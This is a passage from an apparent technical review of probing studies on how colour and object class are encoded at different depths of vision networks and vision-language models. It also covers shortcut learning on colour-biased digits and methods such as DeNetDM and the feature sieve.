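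The evidence that class emerges late is much stronger than the evidence that colour is confined to the early layers. Class accuracy rose through ResNet-50 almost block by block, and category emerged late even when Zeman and colleagues separated it from shape. The most direct measurements of colour start at the last convolutional layer, where an untrained network still scores 100% on colour, so they cannot show whether training weakens colour gradually over many layers or only near the output. Probing for colour at every block of a trained ResNet-50, using balanced images and both familiar and unfamiliar shapes, would settle this.

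Colour was unrelated to the correct answer for the networks trained on Trifeature shapes, so using it could not have helped them. Using colour helps a network learn biased digits, so its colour curve may stay high where the Trifeature networks' curves fell.

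## Depth profiles in vision transformers and vision-language models

Each block of a vision transformer adds to the patch vectors instead of replacing them, so colour could stay readable up to the last layer unless training weakens it. Most of the evidence comes from large networks trained on ordinary photographs, in which an object's colour and its class usually go together. If a probe predicts colour accurately from a late layer, it may therefore be relying partly on class information, which would be less likely with images that balance colour across classes.

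### Neurons that respond to colour

*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková et al., 2025) provides some of the clearest support for the common view that colour appears in early layers and class in late ones, although it attached words to single neurons instead of using probes. It studied four vision transformers, each with 12 blocks and vectors of 768 numbers, that were trained differently. One learned to classify photographs, and another, CLIP, learned to match images with their captions. DINOv2 learned without labels through self-distillation, in which a network's own outputs serve as training targets. The fourth was a masked autoencoder.

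The labelling method, CLIP-Dissect, first uses CLIP to score how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each of 113,305 images. It then finds the images that activate a neuron most and picks the word with the highest value of

score(word) = log E[*p*(word | top images)] − λ log *p*(word)

The first term is high when the word fits the neuron's top images. The second, weighted by λ, lowers the score of words that would fit almost any image.

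Many neurons have no clear label, so Dorszewski and colleagues kept only those that scored above their layer's average, which left roughly 310 to 330 neurons per block. Colour words were the largest category in the first block and had almost vanished by the last. In the first block of the supervised network, 19 neurons had the label "green". Textures and materials were common in the early and middle blocks, while objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. A ResNet-50 showed much the same sequence.

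Colour can remain decodable even when the share of colour neurons falls. Suppose 300 neurons in a late layer each respond slightly more to red objects than to green ones, by 0.3 of a standard deviation, and otherwise vary independently and normally. Any one of them could separate red from green with only 56% accuracy and would probably not be labelled "red", but a probe that added up the responses of all 300 would be right 99.5% of the time.

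Dorszewski and colleagues labelled the output neurons of each block's MLP, so their labels describe only what that MLP adds to the running sum, while a probe on the block's output reads everything accumulated up to that point.

The share of colour neurons rose after the networks were trained further to recognise bird species or types of blood cell. Colour helps with both tasks, which suggests that the decline reflects the demands of the original training task as well as depth.

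Reconstructed images give more direct evidence that colour survives. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) changed the colours of single objects in photographs, for example by setting their hue to red or rotating it by 120 degrees, and then rebuilt the images from a network's internal activations. In a vision transformer, the changes remained visible in reconstructions from every stage. In DETR, a transformer that locates objects in an image, they had almost disappeared in reconstructions from the start of the decoder, which produces the detections. A transformer can apparently lose much of its colour signal, though a failed reconstruction is weaker evidence than a successful one because a probe might still find the colour.

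### Typical colour in greyscale photographs

A probe can predict an object's typical colour even when the image contains no colour. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* measured how well probes do this across its 708 object classes, which span ten typical colours. The researchers fitted probes at every layer of five networks: CLIP, DINOv2, a masked autoencoder, SigLIP (which, like CLIP, learns from images and captions) and Swin-V2 (a transformer whose grid of patches shrinks with depth). They averaged over patches and tested the colour probes on classes the probes had not been trained on.

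The table gives the accuracy at the best layer for four sizes of DINOv2. Always answering "white" would score 13.98%.

| Network | Parameters | Colour photographs | Greyscale | Greyscale, equalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 22 million | 71.1% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| DINOv2-B | 86 million | 77.0% | 48.6% | 43.8% |
| DINOv2-L | 304 million | 79.4% | 51.0% | 46.0% |
| DINOv2-g | 1.1 billion | 80.6% | 51.8% | 48.0% |

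The probe on DINOv2-B scored 63 percentage points above the baseline with colour photographs and 30 points above it with equalised greyscale images, so almost half of the advantage remained without visible colour. The other four networks had similar results, with best-layer accuracies between 40.2% and 42.4% on equalised images.

Greyscale images might still carry a trace of the original colours, so the researchers tested pairs of photographs in which one had been recoloured, such as a strawberry turned blue. They converted both to equalised greyscale. A probe for the new colour stayed close to its baseline, which suggests that the conversion had removed nearly all trace of that colour. Probes for the typical colour scored well above their baselines on both versions, with similar curves across layers. The colour information that these probes detect in greyscale images therefore depends on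 the kind of object, not the colour of its surface.

Since the test classes were new to the probe, it must have used something that unfamiliar objects share with familiar ones of the same colour. This could be a fairly specific resemblance, like that between a banana and a lemon, or a cruder one in texture or material. The researchers count such cues as part of the object-level signal because they claim only that typical colour can be read from what the network encodes about the object.

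The object curve rose with depth in all five networks. The colour curve mostly rose from the early to the middle layers, then fell near the end in some networks, most clearly in the masked autoencoder. The two curves had a strong positive rank correlation in every network. In the late layers of all the networks except the masked autoencoder, the colour probe's prediction matched the typical colour of the object probe's predicted object about 55% to 65% of the time. This rate is higher than the colour probe's accuracy against the true labels, so the two probes' errors seem to be related.

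These results make a late colour curve from photographs hard to interpret. If a probe at the last layer predicts "yellow" for a banana, the layer may encode the yellow of the pixels, or only that the object is a banana or something like one. A colour probe could exceed 40% accuracy even if the network had discarded surface colour completely. Recoloured photographs, shown in colour, would distinguish between these possibilities. A probe trained on ordinary photographs might predict "blue" for the blue strawberry at an early layer and "red" at a late one. The colour curve for ordinary photographs could look flat between those layers even though the probe had switched from using surface colour to using object identity.

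### How the training objective changes the last layers

A masked autoencoder is trained to reconstruct missing pixels, so retaining colour through to the final layer is useful. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, which may mention a red car but seldom the colour of the road. The measurements in *Beyond Color Geometry* fit this difference. Agreement with the human arrangement of colours declined steadily with depth in the networks trained on captions, and also fell in DINOv2. In the larger of two networks trained on ImageNet classes, agreement fell sharply in the middle layers and stayed low, while in the smaller it partly recovered. These measurements compare distances, so they are only weak evidence about how well colour can be decoded.

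The study also fitted linear probes to the networks' final outputs, using photographs in which people had named the colours of the main object and the background. The probes were most accurate for the object's colour on networks trained on captions, and for the background's colour on masked autoencoders. The table gives the difference between the two accuracies.

| Training | Accuracy for object colour minus accuracy for background colour |
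|---|---|
| Images with captions | 12 to 14 points |
| ImageNet classes, or self-distillation | 7 to 11 points |
| Masked autoencoding | 0 to 2 points |

A network can therefore do well on object colour while keeping much less information about a background colour that it might use as a shortcut, such as the green of the cows' pasture.

However, the researchers compared different kinds of output. They averaged over patches for the masked autoencoders, but used the class token for the networks trained on ImageNet classes and a further projection of the output for those trained on captions. An average over patches weights the background by its area, whereas a class token can draw mostly on the object, so some of the difference may come from the readout. The researchers claim only an association with the type of training, because the networks also differ in data, size and patch size.

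How well a probe can read class identity also depends on the training objective. *Objectives Matter* (2023) compared a masked autoencoder with two joint-embedding networks, which learn to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. Replacing the linear class probe with a three-layer one raised the masked autoencoder's ImageNet accuracy by 1.33 percentage points. The joint-embedding networks gained less than half a point from a two-layer probe and nothing from deeper ones. The masked autoencoder's last layer therefore holds some class information that a linear probe misses, but its accuracy still fell short of the others' even with the deeper probe.

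Even in networks trained for general use, class can be easier to read from an intermediate layer than from the last one. Odonnat and colleagues found this for Quickdraw, a set of hand-drawn sketches, even in DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, whose developers had reported that class accuracy rose smoothly with depth. When Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on corrupted ones, the best depth moved earlier as the corruption got worse. How class accuracy changes in the late layers therefore depends on the test images and the module the probe reads, as well as on the network.

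### After training with a language model

A vision-language model answers questions about images. Its vision encoder, often CLIP or SigLIP, turns the image into patch vectors, a connecting network converts them, and a language model processes them along with the question. Further training of the whole system can change the encoder. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* measures this change by fitting the same probes to three encoders before and after such training, using equalised greyscale images. The table gives accuracy at the best layer of each encoder.

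| Encoder and the model it became part of | Typical colour, before | Typical colour, after | Object, before | Object, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, in Molmo | 43.9% | 36.8% | 65.0% | 26.2% |
| CLIP, in mPLUG-Owl | 43.0% | 30.8% | 64.4% | 7.0% |
| SigLIP, in PaliGemma | 43.3% | 42.9% | 73.3% | 71.5% |

In mPLUG-Owl, the object probe's accuracy fell sharply, but the colour probe still scored more than twice the 13.98% baseline. Predicting an object's typical colour evidently does not require identifying the exact object. A coarser category, such as plant or vehicle, may be enough.

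The lost accuracy returned at later stages. In Molmo, typical colour was almost as readable at the first layer of the language model as it had been in the original CLIP, and object accuracy rose towards its original level in later layers. In mPLUG-Owl, most of the recovery in object accuracy happened in the connecting network, before the language model processed the image. Blank images gave accuracies near the baseline, so the language model was not supplying the colours on its own.

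The language model gets all its information about the image from the encoder, so the information must have left the encoder in a form that the probe could not read, perhaps a nonlinear one or one that averaging over patches destroys. Someone who probed only the encoder would have seen a steep drop in the late layers and might have mistaken it for a loss of information. *Line of Sight* (2025) also found that class was readable in the language-model layers of LLaVA-NeXT, and that editing the image vectors there changed the model's answers predictably.

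A model may answer wrongly even when a probe can read the right answer from its layers. The researchers showed the three models the greyscale photographs and asked for the object's visible colour. The models gave the right answer, which was always "gray", only 15% to 23% of the time. When asked for the object's typical colour, PaliGemma was right in 4.1% of cases, although a probe on its language-model layers reached 43.2% accuracy. The probe learned from labelled examples and chose among only ten colours, whereas PaliGemma had to produce a suitable word unaided, so part of the gap may come from the form of its answers.

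### Colour against shape and material

Images of simple rendered objects let researchers compare colour with shape in a way that photographs do not. In *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025) present VLM-Lens, a toolkit that records activations from any layer of many vision-language models. They tested it on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with a separate probe for each kind of question: colour, shape, material, size, number, and yes or no. They probed the middle and last layers of eight models. As a control, they also trained each probe on randomly shuffled labels.

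Colour was the property most clearly distinguished from the shuffled-label control in all the models at both layers. Shape, material and number were harder, although Qwen2-VL, MiniCPM-o and InternVL did well on them, especially in the last layer. For LLaVA-1.5, the difference between real and shuffled labels was small throughout. If these models followed the common picture, colour should have been weaker than shape by the last layer.

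Several features of the design weaken this evidence. The probes had a hidden layer of 512 units, so they measure what a small nonlinear network can read. CLEVR has eight colours but only three shapes and two materials. If the answers are equally common, guessing is right 12.5% of the time for colour and 50% for material, so accuracy for colour can exceed its control by far more before reaching 100%. The control is also weaker than the one Hewitt and Liang designed for words, because a probe trained on shuffled labels should score near chance on new examples however much it can memorise. Beating the control shows that a representation contains information about the answer, but not how easy that information is to read.

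The probes also had to predict answers to questions about, for example, the colour of the small cylinder made of the same material as the big brown thing. A probe can fail this test even at a layer that encodes every colour in the scene, if the model has not identified which object the question refers to.

In a second experiment, Sheta and colleagues showed LLaVA-1.5 images of colour words in mismatched ink, such as "white" written in yellow on a blue background. They compared the model's activations with those for ordinary pictures of each colour. The match was strongest for the background colour, followed by the colour the word named and then the ink colour. In a model that can read, a colour probe trained on images with text could therefore learn to detect either the colour of a surface or the colour a word names.

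### From the image to the answer

Researchers need to control every detail of an image to trace one object's colour all the way to a model's answer. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) drew diagrams of five lettered nodes joined by arrows and asked vision-language models about them. The questions were about either node A, which had one of eight colours and one of five shapes, or the arrow between nodes A and B. The table shows the chance-adjusted accuracy of the models' own answers.

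| Model | Colour of node A | Shape of node A | Direction of the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.85 | 0.66 | −0.01 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.64 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

All four models answered questions about colour better than questions about shape, and none could reliably tell which way an arrow pointed.

Yoshida and colleagues then fitted linear probes to single patches at every layer. In pilot runs, the colour probes were 100% accurate at some patches without identifying node A. The layouts of the training diagrams were random, so a coloured patch belonged to node A only some of the time, but the patch's own colour was still the best guess for node A's colour. In each set of test diagrams, node A was always in the same place, so at that place the guess was always right. The researchers therefore added training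 diagrams with no node A, labelled "absent", so that a probe could no longer rely on the patch's colour alone.

With this correction, the accuracy for node A's colour in Qwen3-VL rose with depth through the vision encoder and was highest at the patches around the node. It changed little in the connecting network or in the language model's image positions. Among the question's words, accuracy jumped at the one that named the node, which suggests that the language model gathers the colour information there once the question has identified the node.

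The rising curve is consistent with the finding that colour is readable from the start, because identifying the colour of node A also requires reading a letter and connecting it with the ink around it. Flachot and colleagues' networks showed a similar rise for surface colour, which has to be inferred using the lighting in the rest of the scene.

The models answer questions about colour well, so the mismatch between probes and answers concerns the arrows. On flowcharts, a second set of images, Qwen3-VL's answers about arrow direction were right exactly 50% of the time, which is chance level, while probes scored above chance in both the encoder and the language model. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the model contains the signal but doesn't use it. However, they score each layer by the accuracy at its best patch. With 200 test images, as in the sets of synthetic diagrams, the accuracy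 at one patch has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the best of 300 independent patches with no information could reach about 60%. A score slightly above chance is therefore weak evidence of a signal, but the scores for node colour are far too high to be due to luck.

To test whether the answers depend on what the probes found, the researchers substituted an average vector for the vector at every patch where a probe beat chance. For comparison, they did the same at an equal number of random patches. On the flowcharts, replacing the patches the probes had picked out halfway through the encoder lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy on node colour by 76.8 points more than replacing random ones. The difference was 44.0 points at the start of the language model and 0.1 at its last tested layer. By that layer the answer no longer depended on the image positions, although a colour probe fitted to them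 would still find the colour there.

The replacement erases everything at a patch, including the letter that identifies the node, so it shows that the model relies on those patches but not that it uses the particular direction the colour probe found. Showing the latter would require swapping the colour and leaving the rest intact.

### Agreement with convolutional networks

In both transformers and convolutional networks, class generally becomes easier to decode with depth, and colour can still be decoded beyond the early layers. The clearest difference is in the last layers, where transformers with nearly the same architecture behave differently depending on their training.

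Class accuracy can also peak before the last layer in transformers, which it did not do in Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50. The difference may have little to do with architecture, because the ResNet-50 was trained on the classes they probed for, while many of the transformers were never trained to predict the probed classes. A convolutional network trained on captions might show the same late decline.

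Position matters more in a vision-language model than in an image classifier like ResNet-50. ResNet-50 averages its features over all positions before it classifies the image, so the classification can only use colour information that survives the averaging. Qwen3-VL passes patch vectors to its language model, and information about a node's colour stays near that node's position until it is needed to answer a question. A pooled colour curve could therefore look weak in such a model even though the colour of each object is available to the language model.

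## What training does when colour also predicts the class

Training networks to classify shape in Trifeature images made colour harder to decode when colour was unrelated to the label. Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on correlated Trifeature images, where colour could help predict the label. They again fitted the probes to uncorrelated images.

### Two cues that predict equally well

In Hermann and Lampinen's first correlated experiment, every shape had its own colour, so a network could learn the labels equally well from either. Texture was unrelated to the label. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on these images, and other copies on images that linked shape and texture in the same way.

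After training, colour was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet and shape much less so. At the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer, shape was harder to decode than in the untrained network, even though it predicted every label correctly. When texture predicted the class instead of colour, shape was easier to decode than texture, and texture accuracy fell below its untrained level at the last convolutional layer. The features ranked the same way in ResNet-50, where shape accuracy also fell below its untrained level when colour was the alternative. Low decoding accuracy for shape therefore doesn't mean that shape was useless for the task.

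Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, gave networks more cues to choose from and examined the networks' answers instead of their layers. They used dSprites, a dataset of small images of simple shapes on a black background, and added four colours. In the training images, colour, shape, scale and orientation all indicated the same one of three labels. The test images contained every combination of these cues, and they scored the networks' answers against each cue in turn. A network that follows one cue perfectly scores 100% for that cue and 33.3% for each of the others.

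The researchers trained a fully connected network, a 20-layer ResNet and a vision transformer, each with ten random initialisations. All three architectures followed colour, with scores near 100%. The fully connected network and the transformer scored at chance for everything else, while the ResNet also responded a little to scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out, scale took its place.

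To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues measured how large a network must be to learn each cue. They kept the layout of the 20-layer ResNet, varied the number of channels, and looked for the smallest version that could learn the cue with less than 1% error on the training images.

| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

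No network they tried was large enough for orientation. The ranking matches the ResNet's preferences, and theoretical work on random networks suggests a reason. If *K*(*f*) is the length of the shortest program that computes a function *f*, the probability that a network with random weights computes *f* is at most about

2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*)

where *a* and *b* are constants that don't depend on *f*. Simple functions therefore occupy far more of the space of possible weights than complex ones, and training is more likely to end at one of them.

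Scimeca and colleagues checked this by training networks to follow a particular cue, disturbing their weights, and retraining them on the ambiguous images. Networks that had followed colour returned to it even after large disturbances, while those that had followed another cue moved towards colour as the disturbance grew. But shape survived larger disturbances than scale, even though the ResNet preferred scale, so the two measures don't fully agree. The number of parameters is only a rough substitute for program length, which no procedure can compute in general.

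The same preference may matter for photographs of people. When ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label in a set of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity. Scimeca and colleagues interpret this as a preference for skin colour, which is plausible but untested. Faces grouped by ethnicity can differ in other ways, and none of the three cues fully accounted for the networks' accuracy.

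### Predicting the preference before training

In Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks, colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier to decode than texture. After training, the networks relied most on colour, then shape, then texture. Probing an untrained network may therefore be a way to predict, with little compute, which feature it will rely on after training.

A likely reason is that the gradient shrinks as the network learns to classify by colour. With a softmax output, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct label's score is *p* − 1, where *p* is the probability the network gives to that label. If the network starts by giving seven labels equal probability, *p* is 1/7 and the gradient has a size of 0.86. If colour is already linearly readable near the output, the final layers can quickly learn to use it. Once they raise *p* to 0.99, the gradient has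 a size of only 0.01, so the training signal for learning anything more from that image, including its shape, is about 86 times weaker than at the start.

This explains why a network may never learn to use shape, but not why shape becomes harder to read than it was with random weights. The weight changes that help the network use colour may disrupt random features that happened to encode shape. Weight decay, which the researchers also used, may have contributed by shrinking weights that the task doesn't maintain.

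The evidence for the forecast covers only two pairs of visual features, because Hermann and Lampinen did not test colour against texture. Which feature a network relies on more can also change with the images. Networks trained on the Trifeature images relied more on shape than on texture, but the AlexNet trained on photographs more often classified images by texture when the two conflicted. A forecast for coloured digits should therefore use those digits, with the same spread of shades that the network will see in training.

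### A colour that is usually right

In the biased digits, colour usually predicts the class correctly, but not always. A second experiment by Hermann and Lampinen is closer to this case. One feature predicted the label perfectly, and another matched the label with a probability that ranged from 0.1 (no link) to 0.9. They expected the second feature to become easier to decode as its link to the label got stronger.

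Training suppressed the second feature by roughly the same amount over most of the range. The feature became slightly easier to read than in the untrained network only at 0.9. ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern after its averaging step. The biased digits lie between 0.9 and 1, so in networks trained on them, colour should be at least as readable in the late layers as in an untrained network. This is an extrapolation from Trifeature, but it suggests that a decline in colour's readability on unbiased images is a poor predictor of what happens on biased ones.

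In a third experiment, Hermann and Lampinen replaced the images with strings of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 digits contained an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 contained a hard feature, which depends on whether two of the digits are equal and therefore requires a nonlinear computation. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied the easy feature's agreement from 50% to 100%. To measure how much a network relied on one feature, they tested it on strings in which the other feature did not predict the label.

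When the easy feature predicted the class 80% of the time and the hard feature 90%, the network relied more on the easy one, which lowers accuracy. The two features make errors independently, so only the hard feature is right in 18% of cases (0.9 × 0.2) and only the easy one in 8% (0.1 × 0.8). The best rule therefore follows the hard feature whenever the two disagree. It is right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for following the easy feature.

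The small training set may have strengthened this preference. The network had about 53,000 weights and only 256 training examples, so it could have memorised the examples where the easy feature predicted the wrong class instead of learning the hard feature. Memorising would be harder with more data.

Probes on the last hidden layer could decode the easy feature fairly easily even when it didn't predict the label, but they could reliably decode the hard feature only when the network used it. Nonlinear probes with 2,048 training examples could recover little more. Successful decoding was therefore good evidence that the network used a feature it had to compute, but not that it used one already linearly readable from the input. Ink colour is the second kind of feature, and digit shape falls somewhere between the two because even random layers make some of it readable.

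A depth profile can also depend on when training stops. When the easy feature agreed with the label only 65% of the time, a probe could decode it with about 75% accuracy before training, while the hard feature was at chance. The network learned the easy feature first. As it learned the hard one, it relied less on the easy feature, which became harder to decode but stayed above chance. A colour curve measured early in training may therefore be higher than one measured at the end.

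### Separate units for colour and shape

A network that has learned to use shape may keep its colour features. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied this in *Complexity Matters* using strings of +1s and −1s. The core feature was the product of a fixed group of entries, and this product was also the label. The spurious feature was the product of a smaller, separate group, and it agreed with the label with a probability they could set. Products of more entries are harder to learn. In one experiment, the core feature used ten entries, the spurious feature used four, and the two agreed 90% of the time.

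The network had one hidden layer of 100 units and received new examples throughout training. Its hidden units separated into two groups. One group's weights stayed concentrated on the spurious entries even after the network had learned the core feature, while the other group gradually developed large weights on the core entries. If colour and shape separate in the same way, colour can remain fully readable from the last hidden layer while the final classifier mostly uses the shape units, which is why retraining only that classifier can reduce a shortcut.

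Qiu and colleagues' two features came from different inputs. Colour and shape may separate less cleanly, because the same pixels carry both. However, Qiu and colleagues also report similar findings on images, including coloured digits and birds on misleading backgrounds.

Strengthening the correlation had little effect on how long the network took to learn the core feature until the correlation passed a threshold, when the time rose sharply. Experiments on Trifeature showed a similar jump at high correlations, but they measured how readable the less reliable feature was, so the two thresholds may have different causes. Qiu and colleagues found that the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly even when the features agreed 99% of the time.

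That result depended on an unlimited supply of new examples. The biased digits have a fixed number of unusually coloured images, and ordinary networks do much worse when that number is smaller. In experiments by Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues, accuracy on balanced digits was again about 78% when 5% of the training images had an unusual colour, but 50.3% when 1% did and 35.3% when 0.5% did.

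### Deeper networks and the preference for colour

Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues argue that a deeper network is more likely to favour colour over digit. They treat each attribute as a set of independent directions in the representation and call the number of directions its rank. Earlier studies had found that later layers use fewer independent directions. If a layer has too few directions to represent every attribute, training should keep the attributes that need the fewest.

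Suppose colour takes up three directions and digit takes up five. A layer with nine usable directions has room for both, but a deeper layer with only three can keep colour but not digit. When both attributes predict the label equally well, the network can drop digit without doing worse on the training images.

Their theorem bounds the probability π that an attribute of rank *r* survives to depth *d*:

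π(*d*) = *O*(ρ(*d*) · *r*^(−*d*))

Here ρ(*d*) is the effective rank of the layer, a measure of how many directions it effectively uses, and *O* means that the probability is at most proportional to the expression in brackets. With ranks of 3 and 5, the bound for colour is (5/3)^*d* times the bound for digit, or 4.6 times at depth 3 and 12.9 times at depth 5.

The theorem assumes that all attributes are equally informative about the label, which is only approximately true of the biased digits. The wider argument also assumes that colour and digit are orthogonal, so they share no directions. This is doubtful because Taylor and Xu found that trained networks encode colour differently for different objects. The researchers assume that digit has the higher rank because it needs more bits to store, but they do not measure either rank directly. The proof also requires a network to keep an attribute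 completely or not at all, whereas the Trifeature networks kept many features partially.

The proof has a gap. Its two lemmas use the same expression for survival, but in the text, survival rises with rank in the first lemma and falls in the second. A simpler calculation supports the second conclusion. If every layer removes a random tenth of the directions, and an attribute survives only when all its directions do, colour survives three layers with a probability of about 0.9⁹, or 0.39, and digit with 0.9¹⁵, or 0.21. After five layers the probabilities are 0.21 and 0.07, so colour's advantage grows from a factor of 1.9 to 2.9. Training does not remove directions at random, so the calculation makes the claim plausible but does not prove it.

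The researchers tested the claim by probing only the penultimate layer of fully connected networks with three, four and five layers, using balanced digits. With random weights, both colour and digit were harder to read in the deeper networks, and digit readability fell faster with depth. Early in training on biased digits, colour became easy to read in both the three-layer and five-layer networks. Digit became more readable in the three-layer network than in the five-layer one, so the gap between colour and digit was larger in the five-layer network.

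These measurements compare the ends of different networks, while a depth profile compares the layers of one network. The difference hardly matters for random weights, because if all the hidden layers have the same width, the second hidden layer of an untrained five-layer network is statistically the same as that of an untrained three-layer network. Training breaks this equivalence, because the gradient that changes an early layer passes through all the layers above it. The result for trained networks therefore doesn't imply that colour gets easier to read from one layer to the next, or that the third layer of a five-layer network resembles the end of a shallower one.

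### Pairing a deep network with a shallow one

DeNetDM, the training method that Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues built on this idea, trains a deep and a shallow network together. It adds their representations and passes the sum to a shared linear classifier:

*p* = softmax(*f*(φ_deep(*x*) + φ_shallow(*x*)))

Once one network handles the images that can be classified by colour, most of the remaining error comes from digits in unusual colours, which pushes the other network towards learning the digit. To test whether depth determines which network learns colour and which learns the digit, the researchers compared this pair with two networks of equal depth. In the training set, 1% of the digits had an unusual colour. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

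| Depths of the pair | Network | Digits in unusual colours | Digits in their usual colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | First | 44.9% | 74.9% |
| 5 and 5 | Second | 17.3% | 88.6% |
| 5 and 3 | Five layers | 1.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 and 3 | Three layers | 83.2% | 88.3% |

With unequal depths, the deeper network followed colour almost exclusively and the shallower one mostly recognised digits. The standard deviation for unusual colours was at most one percentage point in both networks. With equal depths, it was 22 points for the first network and 8 for the second, because chance decided which network learned which feature. With unequal depths, the roles stayed the same even when the shallower network had more parameters. One sentence in the paper's review of related work reverses these roles, but the theorem, the probes and these results all indicate that the deeper network follows colour.

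The paired networks compete, so this experiment shows how they divide the work rather than what each would learn alone. Relative depth seems to matter more than any fixed number of layers. In the full method, a third network learns from the pair, and it identified 80.4% of the digits in unusual colours when the pair had six and seven layers, so a six-layer network can evidently serve as the shallower one. With six and eight layers, the figure was only 69.6%, so a larger difference in depth doesn't always help.

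Results on photographs are less regular. The researchers trained ResNets on small pictures of objects in which each class usually had its own kind of corruption, such as blur or snow. After 200 training steps, a probe identified the corruption with nearly 99% accuracy in every network. Accuracy for the object was 18.7% in ResNet-8, 24.3% in ResNet-32 and 12.9% in ResNet-50. The number in each name is the network's depth. The deepest network did worst, as expected from the argument, but ResNet-32 did better than ResNet-8, which may lack the capacity to recognise the objects.

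Depth doesn't prevent a network from learning the digit either. The third network for the coloured digits was as deep as the one that followed colour. When 0.5% of the training digits had unusual colours, it classified 74.7% of balanced digits correctly, compared with 35.3% for ordinary training.

### Simple cues in shallow layers

Several methods for removing shortcuts start from a seemingly opposite idea, that simple cues come from shallow computation. In *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) assume that simple features become available in early layers, spread through the rest of the network, and prevent it from learning complex ones.

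The feature sieve attaches a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer. The auxiliary network learns to predict the label from that layer without changing the main network. At regular intervals, the method freezes the auxiliary network and adjusts the layers below it until its output gives every class the same probability. This erases the features that made the label easy to predict at that depth, so the layers above have to rely on other features to classify the images.

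The researchers tried this on red 0s and green 1s, where colour and shape each predicted the class perfectly. On test images with random colours, an ordinary network classified 57.0% of the digits correctly, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, while a network with the sieve classified 99.5% correctly. The researchers had chosen the sieve's settings using validation images with random colours, which provided some information about which feature to erase.

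A harder test joined each digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and the digit and vehicle again predicted the same label. The digit's shape was the simple cue. The sieve reduced reliance on the digit to chance, but accuracy from the vehicle alone rose only from 58.1% to 62.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. Removing an easy cue evidently does not guarantee that the network learns the difficult one well.

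Tiwari and Shenoy also probed the layers of a ResNet-50 on these joined images. With ordinary training, the vehicle was partly readable in the earlier layers and less readable in the later ones, where the digit dominated. With the sieve, the digit was weaker in the early layers and the vehicle was easier to read near the output. So when a simpler cue also predicts the label, the core feature can become less readable with depth, whereas in the common picture it becomes more readable in the late layers.

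Colour is sometimes the harder cue. In the same study, Tiwari and Shenoy trained a ResNet-18 to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where nearly all the people with blond hair were women. Gender was easier to read than hair colour after ordinary training, but hair colour was easier to read after training with the sieve. This comparison is less clean than the ones above, because hair colour and gender were almost as strongly linked in the images used for probing as in the training images. Tiwari and Shenoy also warn that simple, spurious and early-layer features are not the same thing.

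In *OccamNets*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2022) design a network that favours using fewer layers. After each block of layers there is an exit, with its own classifier and a gate that determines whether to stop there or continue. During training, later exits concentrate on images that the earlier gates tended to pass on. The network also learns to base its answer on fewer places in the image. Shrestha et al. report that OccamNets match or outperform existing methods on several biased datasets.

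Their design contains both ideas about depth. The first exit gives extra weight to images it already classifies confidently, in order to exaggerate the bias. The finished network never uses this exit for an answer, which fits the assumption that a few layers are enough to find a spurious cue. But the other exits encourage the network to use only as much depth as each image needs. Shrestha and colleagues justify this by calling digit shape the simple hypothesis and a combination of shape, colour, texture and background the complex one. They call a rule simple if it uses few cues, whereas Scimeca and colleagues measure simplicity by the size of the network needed to learn one cue.

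### How both claims about depth can hold

A cue can be available after little computation and still have its greatest advantage over another cue at the end of a deep network. Suppose the adjusted accuracy for colour is 0.95 at the first layer and 0.9 at the last hidden layer, while the accuracy for digit falls from 0.8 to 0.4. A shallow network could then use either cue, but colour would be much easier for a deeper one to use. The feature sieve depends on colour being available early, while DeNetDM depends on additional layers preserving colour better than digit.

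Depth can strengthen a network's preference for colour, but shallow networks also prefer simple cues. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) show this for networks with one hidden layer in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. Scimeca and colleagues' fully connected network followed colour even though it had no convolutions or attention that might have favoured it. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), fully connected networks could use one simple feature and 249 complex ones. Randomising all the complex features left their performance perfect, while randomising the simple one reduced it to chance.

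These results suggest that in a network trained on biased digits, probe accuracy for colour stays high through to the output, while probe accuracy for the digit may level off or fall in the late layers. No study described here has measured both at every layer of such a network.

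## Editing colour and shape inside the network

A depth profile cannot show whether the network's predictions depend on colour if colour stays readable up to the output, as it probably does in a network trained on biased digits. Suppose the last hidden layer holds two numbers per image. The colour number *c* is +1 for red ink and −1 for green, and the shape number *s* is +1 for a 3 and −1 for a 7. The network computes the score *ac* + *bs*, where *a* and *b* are its output weights, and outputs "3" if the score is positive and "7" if negative.

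| *a* | *b* | Score for a red 3 | Score for a green 3 | Answer for a green 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 7 |

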